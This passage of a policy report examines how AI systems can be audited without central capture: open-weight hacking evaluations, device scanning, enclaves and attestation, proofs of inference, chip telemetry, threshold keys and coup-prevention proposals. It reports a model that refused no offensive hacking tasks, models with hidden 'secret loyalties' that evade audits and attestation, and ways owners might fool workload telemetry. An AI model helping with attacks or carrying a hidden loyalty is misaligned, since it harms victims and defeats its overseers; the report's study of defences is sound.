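In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the filtered model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well on three simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to remove. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model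 matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

Data filtering is probably hard to apply to hacking, because the knowledge that lets a model repair programs also lets it break them. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen overlaps less with everyday work, so a developer might remove more of it without making the model less useful.

Moonshot argues that it did not want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what closed models already had, and that open models help defenders check old software. Maier takes this argument seriously and credits the company with publishing an unusual comparison. But outsiders cannot check either score, because Moonshot used an internal test and did not release the unfiltered version.

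Governments can test open-weight models before release too, if the developer gives them access in time. In July, shortly before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not block offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder. Moonshot released the weights anyway, and neither institute had the power to stop it. The test still gave defenders some warning, and early warning matters more for an open-weight model because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

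### Checks by cloud companies and employers

Private use may become visible again when it grows large. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that companies supplying computing power could help oversee AI agents that people deploy for themselves, because a large deployment needs more hardware than most people own.

Most people who want to run the strongest open-weight models will still have to rent servers. Kimi K3, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro is built, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights alone would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter. The cloud company will know who pays and how much computing they use, but it will not normally see their prompts. It can cut customers off if it learns of a crime.

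A cloud company cannot help audit a model that someone runs on their own gaming computer. Modified models on Hugging Face most commonly have about eight billion parameters, which take up 4 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter. Nobody outside the home would notice such a model running unless the computer's chips reported their activity.

Employers can audit local models more easily because they own the machines. A company can list the programs on its laptops, search for model files, and scan its own network for Ollama, as SentinelLABS and Censys did across the internet. It can also give staff an approved model on a company server that keeps logs. This may work better than a ban, since staff with a convenient tool have less reason to hide another one. SentinelLABS recommends protecting local models with passwords, monitoring and network controls, as with any other system that outsiders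 can reach.

An employer's logs still won't cover a model on an employee's own phone. They also give the employer some of a central provider's power, on a smaller scale. A manager who can search the logs for leaked trade secrets can also search them for employees who asked how to form a union. The harm is limited to the company, though, and employees can ask private questions on their own devices.

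### Scanning on the device

The most direct substitute for a provider's monitoring would be software on the user's device that looks for misuse and reports it. Apple planned something similar for photographs in August 2021, to find known images of child sexual abuse on American customers' iPhones. The plan had four steps:

1. Child-safety organisations would supply hashes of known images, and Apple would store an encrypted list of them on every phone.
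2. Before uploading a photograph to Apple's iCloud service, the phone would compute its hash, using a method that tolerated small changes such as resizing, and compare it with the list.
3. The phone would attach the result to the photograph in encrypted form.
4. If about 30 photographs in an account matched, Apple could decrypt those results, and a member of staff would check them before reporting the account.

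Apple would have learned nothing about customers below the threshold, which made the plan more private than searching everyone's photographs on a server. Critics' main objection was that a government could later order Apple to add protest posters or banned cartoons to the list, and the same software would detect them just as well. Owners could have checked that their phone had the same list as everyone else's, but not which images it was searching for, because they could not have read the list.

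Apple promised to refuse such orders. It also said it would include only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied. This would have stopped one government from quietly adding an image through one organisation, but not from passing a law that required Apple to change the system. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023, it accepted much of the critics' case, saying that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

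Scanning conversations with a local model would be harder to limit than Apple's planned image scanning. Apple would have searched for copies of particular images, but people can word a harmful request in many ways, so the scanner would need to classify requests by meaning. It would wrongly flag many innocent people, as providers' classifiers do. Changing what it looked for would take only an update, as with the filter that Apple reportedly has to run on Chinese iPhones.

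The scanner would also have to be beyond the user's control, or people with something to hide would switch it off. Apple could ensure this on iPhones, but the owner of a Linux computer can remove any program. The scanner would therefore mostly monitor ordinary phone users and miss people who took the trouble to avoid it. A government could ban computers that let their owners remove the scanner, but whoever controlled the scanner's updates could then monitor every private machine.

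## Can secure hardware and cryptography allow auditing without central control?

Secure hardware offers an alternative to scanning people's own devices. With it, the operator of a central server cannot see what users ask, and outsiders can check what software the server runs. Related techniques let an auditor test a confidential model, or let a company prove which model produced an answer.

### Remote attestation

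Most of these techniques rely on remote attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor, which derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When the server starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before running it. The chip signs these hashes, called measurements, together with a random number that the person checking has just sent, which stops the server's owner from replaying an old signed statement.

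A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to publish their source code in a form that compiles to an identical file every time. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare hashes, so one honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substituted program. Nobody can do this for the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because Intel and AMD keep that code closed.

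Engineers usually combine attestation with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key that never leaves the chip. The machine's owner can switch the enclave off but should not be able to read its contents.

### A request to Private Cloud Compute

Suppose the tenant with the rental contract asks an iPhone to summarise it, and the task is too hard for the model on the phone. Apple describes what happens next:

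1. The phone puts together the text, the name of the model it needs and some settings. It adds a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the tenant.
2. The phone contacts Apple through a relay that another company runs, so Apple does not learn the phone's internet address.
3. Apple's load balancer, which shares out the work, offers the phone a small group of servers.
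4. The phone checks the servers' certificates and compares their signed measurements with a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove one without outsiders noticing.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.
6. One of these servers decrypts the contract, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

Apple built the servers without remote login or general-purpose logging, so its staff have no easy way to copy a request while fixing a fault. Only a fixed set of performance measurements can leave the server. The storage encryption keys change at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

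The small group of servers in the third step limits what an intruder can gain. Suppose Apple had 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request to 20 of them, chosen at random (these numbers are invented). An intruder who controlled one server could decrypt at most one request in 500, and could not choose whose. To read a particular person's requests, the intruder would need to attack much more widely, which Apple expects it would detect.

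Private Cloud Compute protects users less well against Apple, because Apple approves the software that phones will accept. If a government forced Apple to approve a version that kept records of users' requests, phones would send requests to it. But Apple would have to enter that version in the public log, where researchers would see it at once. They might wait 90 days to learn what the software did, because Apple has promised to publish the software behind each entry within that time.

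An outside researcher has already found a serious flaw using testing tools that Apple gives the public. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the flaw, which was in the code that sets up a server as it starts and could have undermined the system's privacy guarantees. Apple paid a $150,000 reward.

When Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, it added a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware involved. For parts that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent hardware vendors. It also warned that the service's full set of protections would be phased in during a preview in summer 2026. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple was keeping its own servers running alongside Google's and planned to update its public security guide later in the year.

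### Google's and Meta's versions

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for phone features. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) makes much the same promises as Apple, including that Google staff cannot read requests. Meta runs a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. The three companies differ mainly in how much outsiders can check.

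| | Apple | Google, at launch | Meta, as described in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server software | Every production version, plus some source code | Hashes of the programs, but not the programs themselves | Hashes in a log that another company keeps, with software for researchers to follow |
| Check before sending data | The phone checks servers against the public log | The phone checks the first server, and Google's internal systems check those behind it | The app checks the server against the log |
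| Independent research | Public testing tools and rewards | Hired auditors, with rewards to follow | Hired auditors and rewards |

Hired auditors can find problems in code that the public cannot see, but nobody else can repeat their work. Google hired NCC Group, a security company, to examine such code. According to The Hacker News (2025), NCC Group found three problems with the attestation and a weakness in the relay that could, under certain conditions, reveal who sent a request. Google rated the relay weakness as low risk because so many people use the system that an attacker would struggle to match a request to a person. NCC Group (2025) also said it could not fully cover some components, including the relay and parts of the attestation.

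Google has promised to let outside experts inspect the evidence that its servers exchange. Until it does, users must trust what Google says about the servers that run the model, much as they would with an ordinary cloud service, although outsiders have reviewed the system's design.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced that Private AI Compute would gain a persistent memory. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that an assistant could then remember things across a user's devices. This is convenient but weakens one protection against capture. If a server deletes every request, someone who takes over the service next year cannot recover this year's conversations. With a persistent memory, those conversations still exist, and their privacy depends on the encryption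 and on every later version of the software.

### What the operator can no longer see

A provider that cannot read requests cannot search them for misuse. This may not matter much for message summaries, but companies have begun to offer the same protection for their most capable models. OpenAI started testing "private inference" with a small group of business customers in November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has added it to a service for businesses. It plans to publish the software that serves its models so that auditors can confirm that the software keeps no logs (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

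Providers of these services still know which business is paying, and they can check a customer's identity before granting access. If the customer then uses the model to plan a cyberattack and the victim complains, the provider has no prompts to review. Apple's single-use credentials also hide the user's account, so even if a server detected a harmful request, there would be no account to report.

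The operator can regain some ability to detect misuse by putting a filter inside the enclave. The filter could refuse harmful requests, or send the operator a warning that names the customer and the broken rule without revealing the text. If the operator changed the filter to look for political speech, the enclave's measurement would change, so outsiders could notice and ask why. Outsiders could not have detected such a change under Apple's abandoned plan to scan photographs, because they could not read its list of images. But misusers could also study a published filter to find requests that it misses.

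Operators can gather usage statistics the same way. Google says that when it needs to know how people use Private AI Compute, software inside enclaves combines the data and releases only anonymous totals. This resembles Anthropic's Clio, except that the operator cannot quietly lower the privacy thresholds and read the conversations. The totals could show that requests about hacking had doubled, but not who made them.

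### Audits inside an enclave

Enclaves can also protect a model and its examiner from each other. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a test in which the auditor never gets the weights and the company never sees the questions:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. An enclave starts and produces an attestation that includes a new public key.
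3. The company and the auditor each check the attestation, then use the key to encrypt their material and send it in.
4. The enclave runs the test and calculates a single overall result.
5. The enclave signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the weights, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.

When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's weights match the hash in the log, and signs the reply. A provider that tested one model and served another would fail this check. Outsiders who can only send queries have struggled to detect such a switch.

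The 2025 prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to four bits, in an enclave on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. At the prices in the paper, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors without one and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the unprotected processors and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the unprotected processors with the GPU.

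Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses GPU enclaves to cost about five times as much as ordinary inference. For models too large to test in full, they suggest testing a quantised copy and treating the result as an approximation. The approximation could be misleading, since quantising R1 1776 brought back refusals that the full version did not have.

Google tried a similar idea on a commercial model in 2026, as *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that August. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with safety questions that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own confidential questions about harmful content. The model ran in an enclave on one Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Two years earlier, Anthropic and the UK institute had tried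 the method with only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, based on tests that Nvidia published in 2023. They had more trouble with legal agreements and code review than with the computing.

Both sides have to approve all the code before it runs, in case it could smuggle data out, but a company may not want to reveal how its software works. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's software relied on too many functions of its own for this to be practical in the pilot. AVERI agreed to go ahead with some code it could not inspect.

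Google also verified the attestation in the pilot. An enclave should protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them, but in this case the cloud company also owned the model that AVERI was testing. The enclave still protected AVERI better than a promise not to keep logs would have, though AVERI would have been safer with a cloud company that had no stake in the result.

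The method might be more valuable for examining training data than for questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger found traces of a secret loyalty in training data when questioning the model had failed. In principle, an auditor's program could search a company's training data inside an enclave and release only the suspicious examples, or a count of them. The company would have to prove that it had supplied all the data, and attestation during training might help it do so.

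### Proofs of inference

A company can also prove which model produced an answer without secure hardware. It first publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, reveals nothing useful about them but prevents the company from switching to different weights later. With each answer, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produce that answer from the user's prompt but doesn't reveal the weights.

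These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. To check that A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random column *r* and compare A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million. If the verifier is not allowed to see the weights, the company needs further cryptography, and producing the proof then takes a lot of computation.

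Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion parameters had run an inference correctly. A GPU can run the inference itself in about a second, so producing the proof took hundreds of times as long. That delay could be acceptable for a disputed medical or legal decision, but not for every message to a chatbot.

A method that needs less computation works if the checker has a copy of the model's weights. TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, stores a small fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations as it writes. The checker runs the prompt and answer through their own copy and compares the fingerprints. This suits an open-weight model on a rented server. For a closed model, only someone the developer trusts with the weights could run this check.

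| Method | Model in the demonstration | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audit in an enclave on ordinary processors (2025) | Llama-3.1-8B, quantised | 2.2 times the same kind of processor without an enclave |
| Audit in a GPU enclave (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | Less than 5% extra, from Nvidia's earlier tests |
| Zero-knowledge proof, zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes for each proof |
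| Fingerprint, TOPLOC (2025) | About 8 to 10 billion parameters | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, plus the checker's own computing |

Either kind of proof can assure a user that the answer came from the right model, but the provider still sees the prompt. The user therefore gains no extra privacy, and the provider can keep its logs and look for misuse.

### Chips that report location or workload

Regulators may want to know where large amounts of computing are happening without reading anyone's prompts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways hardware could help. The simplest already exist. Cloud companies keep billing records, and software can distinguish AI training from other work by its use of power, memory and networks. One classifier was right 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers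 who disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate.

A chip could instead count its own calculations. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip could each check whether the owner still has permission to compute. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but the blocks have no single protective casing.
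- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure could watch everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Engineers could protect it more easily, but one successful attack would defeat it, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.
- Software could use the performance counters that chips like the H100 already have. This would cost least, but Ansari considers it the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults.

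The first design would take little space, since its 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each total 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Time is the greater obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and a rule that depends on a few manufacturers would be harder to enforce. These counters would be most useful to countries that don't trust each other, but they are among the least developed of the 20 mechanisms.

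In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) try to measure a GPU's workload without trusting the chip or its owner. An inspector sends the GPU puzzles at random times and measures how long the answers take, because a GPU that is busy with something else will answer late. Some puzzles need many calculations at once, some need a long sequence of calculations, and others test matrix multiplication or whether data is in the GPU's own memory.

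The inspector sets a minimum rate of answers, λ, and accepts the GPU if its average time per answer is no more than 1/λ. At two answers per second, for example, the limit is half a second, so a GPU that averages 0.4 seconds passes. A GPU that averages 0.7 seconds fails, and is probably doing other work.

Monfared and colleagues found that delays in answering the puzzles can reveal meaningful patterns of GPU use, but they describe the measurements as rough indicators, not proof. Solving the puzzles uses electricity, and the delays show only that a GPU is busy, not what it is doing. An owner might also answer the puzzles with one GPU while doing secret work on a second, undeclared one.

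Location is easier to establish. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a signed challenge from a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer without moving its secret key to another machine. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from response times.

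Reports about location and quantity would give someone who captured the system little more help than a stolen register of data centres. They are also of little use for detecting misuse, since a cluster of GPUs does similar amounts of computing whether it is used to design medicines or malware.

### Remote shut-off

The same hardware could let someone disable a chip. Under some proposals, a chip would run only while it held a valid licence, so a regulator could disable a smuggled chip by refusing to renew its licence. A government could also disable its opponents' data centres by refusing to renew the licences of chips in lawful use.

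The US Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips for export and make companies report chips that end up in the wrong place. As introduced, it called for a study of further security mechanisms but did not require a shut-off function. It had not become law by the end of 2025.

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit any such function. He also said that a permanent function the owner cannot control is very different from software that an owner chooses to install to lock a lost phone. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose a shut-off function, because some countries it sells to might refuse to buy chips that have one. Its security argument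 is still good, and Sastry and colleagues gave a similar warning even though they favour regulating computing power.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions but published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that there was one.

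A country that believes its chips can be shut off from abroad has a reason to build its own chips, even if it is wrong. Any reporting scheme would then cover fewer chips. A chip whose only remote function is to report its location should worry buyers less, but they need to be able to confirm that it has no other remote functions, which is hard when the firmware is closed.

### The limits of trusted hardware

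Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is good. The flaw that Sentry reported was in software that Apple had published, so a server running that software could have produced the measurements a phone expected. Attestation also wouldn't reveal a model's secret loyalty, because a model with one still has a valid hash.

An enclave also protects only what happens inside it. In November 2026, OpenRouter disconnected three providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), one was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. A prompt may pass through other companies' software before it reaches an enclave, so this does not show that anyone broke into one. Customers should therefore ask where their data is encrypted and who handles it before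 that.

Users of an enclave have to trust the chip maker's keys, because anyone who obtained them could vouch for a fake enclave. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys for its own servers. The requirement for two independent vendors in Google's data centres improves on this, but only a few companies can supply suitable processors. Google makes its own processors, but it chose AMD's to secure the first confidential version of its AI chips, as reported in TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

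Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves' protections, in some cases using physical access to the machine and inexpensive equipment. Intel and AMD have replied that they do not design these products to resist such physical attacks. According to Monfared and colleagues, Nvidia also excludes advanced physical attacks from those its confidential computing is meant to withstand. This is reasonable if a trustworthy company guards the data centre, but much less reassuring if the auditor suspects the data centre's owner, as an inspector checking another state's compliance with a treaty would.

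Apple tries to make physical attacks difficult and easy to detect. It photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution before sealing them, fits a tamper-detection switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers arrive. Ansari thinks treaties should also aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can resist every attack. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports the technology, argues that the list of its known vulnerabilities grows every year and that the systems for checking attestations do not yet work at scale.

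Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on hardware from several makers. Suppose two kinds of enclave each have a 5% chance of being broken, independently of each other. An attacker must break both to fake the result on both, and the chance of that is 0.25%. But breaking either one is enough to steal the weights or the questions, so adding the second enclave raises the chance of theft from 5% to 9.75%. A company with valuable weights and an auditor who wants a reliable result may therefore disagree about whether to use a second maker.

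### What each technique changes

| Technique | Effect on auditing | Effect on capture |
|---|---|---|
| Attested private cloud | Outsiders can check the software, but the operator sees less misuse | Insiders and thieves find it harder to get users' data, while the vendor still chooses the model |
| Audit in an enclave | Outsiders can test a confidential model | An evaluator cannot take the weights, but the provider keeps control of the service |
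| Proof of inference | Users can confirm which model answered | A provider or intruder cannot secretly switch models |
| Chip that reports location or workload | Regulators can find and measure large clusters | Little, if the chip can only report |
| Remote shut-off | None by itself | Whoever holds the keys gains a new way to take control |

Private clouds and audits in enclaves are the most useful of these today, because they run on hardware that companies can already buy. They show that a central service can be open to inspection without holding readable records of its users. An attested private cloud weakens the link between auditing and capture for the server's software. The earlier argument assumed that anyone who could inspect a system could also use it to spy. A private cloud also makes central servers less useful for detecting misuse, since their main advantage was that the operator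 could see what users did.

Attestation could also make private machines easier to audit. A person who runs a model at home could prove to a bank's website that the model is unmodified and has its filters on, without revealing any conversations. Some banking apps already refuse to run on phones whose owners have altered the operating system. But if enough websites required this kind of proof, whoever decided which models were acceptable would have power over machines that other people own.

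## Can control of large AI systems be divided among several parties?

Secure hardware can show which software a server is running, but somebody still has to decide which software to approve. Several parties can share that decision even if all the computers are in one building. In other networks, many people lend computers but only a few of them have control.

### Keys that several people hold

Under threshold control, an action such as changing, releasing or shutting off a model goes ahead only if at least *k* of *n* key holders approve it. In the simplest version, called a multisig, each holder signs the request with a separate key and software counts the signatures.

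Holders can also keep shares of a single secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To let any three of five holders recover the secret, the person dividing it draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three of these points determine the parabola, which reveals the secret. Two points fit a different parabola for every possible secret, so two holders learn nothing about it by combining theirs.

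Once three holders have decrypted the weights onto a server, whoever controls that server may be able to copy the weights and use them without the holders' consent. Secret sharing therefore protects stored weights better than weights in use, unless the server is an enclave that prevents copying.

Suppose five bodies each hold a key to a national AI service: the company that built it, a regulator, a court, a university and a consumer group. It takes any three of them to change or stop the service. If the company, the regulator and the court collude, they can install a model that serves them, and the other two can only object. The arrangement can also fail because too few holders act. If the service starts attacking hospitals' computers and three holders cannot be reached or refuse to help, the other two cannot stop it.

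In general, *k* colluding holders can act, and *n* − *k* + 1 absent or obstructive holders can block action. The table shows how the threshold affects both risks using invented probabilities, with each holder independently having a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 20% chance of not answering in time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that corrupt holders can act alone | Chance that too few holders answer |
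|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

No row suits every action, so it makes sense to set different thresholds for different actions. Changing or releasing a model could need four approvals, since a delay of a few days rarely does much harm, while stopping it could need two. Corrupt holders would then have an 8.1% chance of being able to stop the service for no good reason, which matters if hospitals depend on it. One compromise would let two holders stop the service for a day but require a third to keep it off for longer.

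The five holders also have to be independent. If one president appoints the heads of the regulator, the court and the university, that president may control three keys. A reader of Forethought's work on coups raised a similar worry, without fully endorsing it, that leaders could use the danger of an AI-enabled coup to justify appointing their allies to supervise AI companies.

At least one developer uses a limited form of threshold control. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Under this rule, no employee can copy the weights alone, and a thief needs more than one stolen account. But both parties presumably work for Anthropic, so the rule does little to restrain the company's leaders.

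Under terms OpenAI agreed to when it restructured in October 2025, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a release that the company's managers want. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so the committee is less independent than it might appear. There seems to be no public example of a major developer giving outside bodies keys to its weights or a formal vote on major changes.

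### Remedies for coup risk

Forethought's proposals for preventing AI-enabled coups would divide authority, though not necessarily with keys. It wants developers and governments to agree on rules for models, such as obeying the law and refusing to help anyone seize power illegally. These rules could partly replace the check provided by soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order.

Under a rule like this, a commander still gives the orders, but whoever wrote the rule has already decided which orders the model will refuse. The rule offers no protection if the commander can rewrite it alone. It also has to remain in place after purchasing negotiations. The Pentagon objected to restrictions that went beyond the law, but it might find a rule against helping with illegal coups harder to oppose in public.

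Forethought also wants developers to audit models for secret loyalties and to protect those models against unauthorised changes. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that auditors need access to the training data, which so far only a few embedded evaluators have. Using several auditors would help if they examined different evidence or reported to different bodies, but auditors who all sent the same questions to a finished model would probably all miss the same loyalty.

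The proposal to share capabilities addresses exclusive access. If a company's executives can use a model that is exceptionally good at strategy or hacking, other parties should be able to use it too, so they can check what the executives are doing and defend themselves. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview this way through Project Glasswing, but it chose the recipients itself. A stronger version would guarantee access to bodies with a duty to oversee the powerful, such as legislatures and courts. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee how governments use AI, so they would need technical staff as well as access to the models.

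Forethought recommends that governments buy AI from several independent providers. A secret loyalty in one company's model would then affect only part of the government. How much this helps depends on how the government divides the work. If three companies each supply a third of an automated army, a coup leader who controls one of them may still have enough force, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. It is safer to make systems from different suppliers check one another. For example, an order to move armed robots into the capital could need approval from two out of three models, each from a different company, so that one disloyal model could not approve it alone.

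### Several suppliers with the same dependencies

In summer 2025, the Pentagon signed similar agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This made it less dependent on any one company, but it also weakened each company's ability to refuse a use it objected to. When Anthropic kept its bans on two uses, the department could turn to OpenAI. Buying from several suppliers therefore does not protect the public from the buyer, and may even make it easier for the buyer to get what it wants.

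The suppliers also share many dependencies. OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to rent $38 billion of computing from AWS, which also hosts Claude. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use, including chips that Google and Amazon designed to reduce their reliance on Nvidia. As in the earlier model with five operators, one shared weakness can remove much of the protection that separate companies provide.

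Some of these dependencies are more dangerous than others. Someone who took control of a cloud company could interrupt several AI services within minutes. Someone who took control of TSMC could cut off the supply of new chips but could not switch off those already sold, so customers would have time to react.

A shared government is the hardest dependency to remove, since American law applies to all four of the Pentagon's suppliers. The government could have demanded of all four what it demanded of Anthropic. Buying a foreign model would reduce this risk but create a dependency on another government. For a small country, using models from two rival powers might be the best protection available, because those powers are unlikely to cooperate in capturing it.

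### Publicly owned computers

Governments can also provide an alternative to the large cloud companies by owning computers themselves. Hundreds of projects share JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how a group led by the company Domyn and two Fraunhofer institutes prepared to train a very large model there. A European programme selected the group to build an open model that has at least 400 billion parameters and supports all 24 official EU languages.

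The group tested the training speed of a design with about 952 billion parameters, but did not produce a finished model. JUPITER is designed for science in general, and the connections between its machines are slow for this kind of work. On 384 chips, the group raised the speed from 90 to about 1,300 tokens per second per chip, or roughly 500,000 in total. At that rate, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 232 days. Ten such sets of chips working together could in theory finish in a little over three weeks, but the other projects would have to give up some of their time.

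Public ownership gives researchers an alternative if commercial clouds refuse them or charge too much. They still depend on Nvidia, which supplies JUPITER's chips, and on the public bodies that decide who gets time on the machine. A government could use those decisions to favour friendly projects. This is harder when several countries share the decisions, but sharing them requires more negotiation.

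Private donors can also support open projects, but the projects then depend on those donors. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a large training run that anyone could follow live. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife, Lori, donated the computing. The public can examine how such a model learns but has no say over whether the donation continues.

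A publicly supported project can also publish enough for outsiders to audit its training. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded research consortium, released the model Prelude 9B on 2 December 2026. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the release includes the weights, earlier versions saved during training, the code and the logs. OpenEuroLLM has published the data for the main phase of training and is preparing the rest. Auditors will need it, because a small amount of late training can change a model's behaviour considerably.

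### Pooling many owners' computers

People can combine their own machines instead of relying on a government or a company. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computers and no central organisation coordinates them. The paper found that no training system was yet fully decentralised in 2025. A project may still depend on one server to combine everyone's work, or on one organisation to assign tasks.

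Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI trained on the Bittensor network, came closer than earlier attempts because participants did not need approval to join. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how a round of training worked:

1. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps on an assigned portion of the data.
2. The participant's software calculated how the weights had changed. From each block of 4,096 changes, it kept the 64 largest and saved the remainder for later rounds.
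3. The participant uploaded these changes to storage run by the company Cloudflare.
4. A program called a validator tested a sample of the contributions to see whether they improved the model, and selected which ones to use.
5. Every participant downloaded the selected changes and applied their average, so all the copies matched again.

The second step makes training over ordinary internet connections practical. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits. Each of the 64 selected changes needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so sending them takes 896 bits, about 146 times less.

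The table compares the largest pooled runs. It estimates the number of calculations by the usual rule of multiplying parameters by tokens by six.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
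| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Early run only | Probably far fewer | 48 machines in five data centres |

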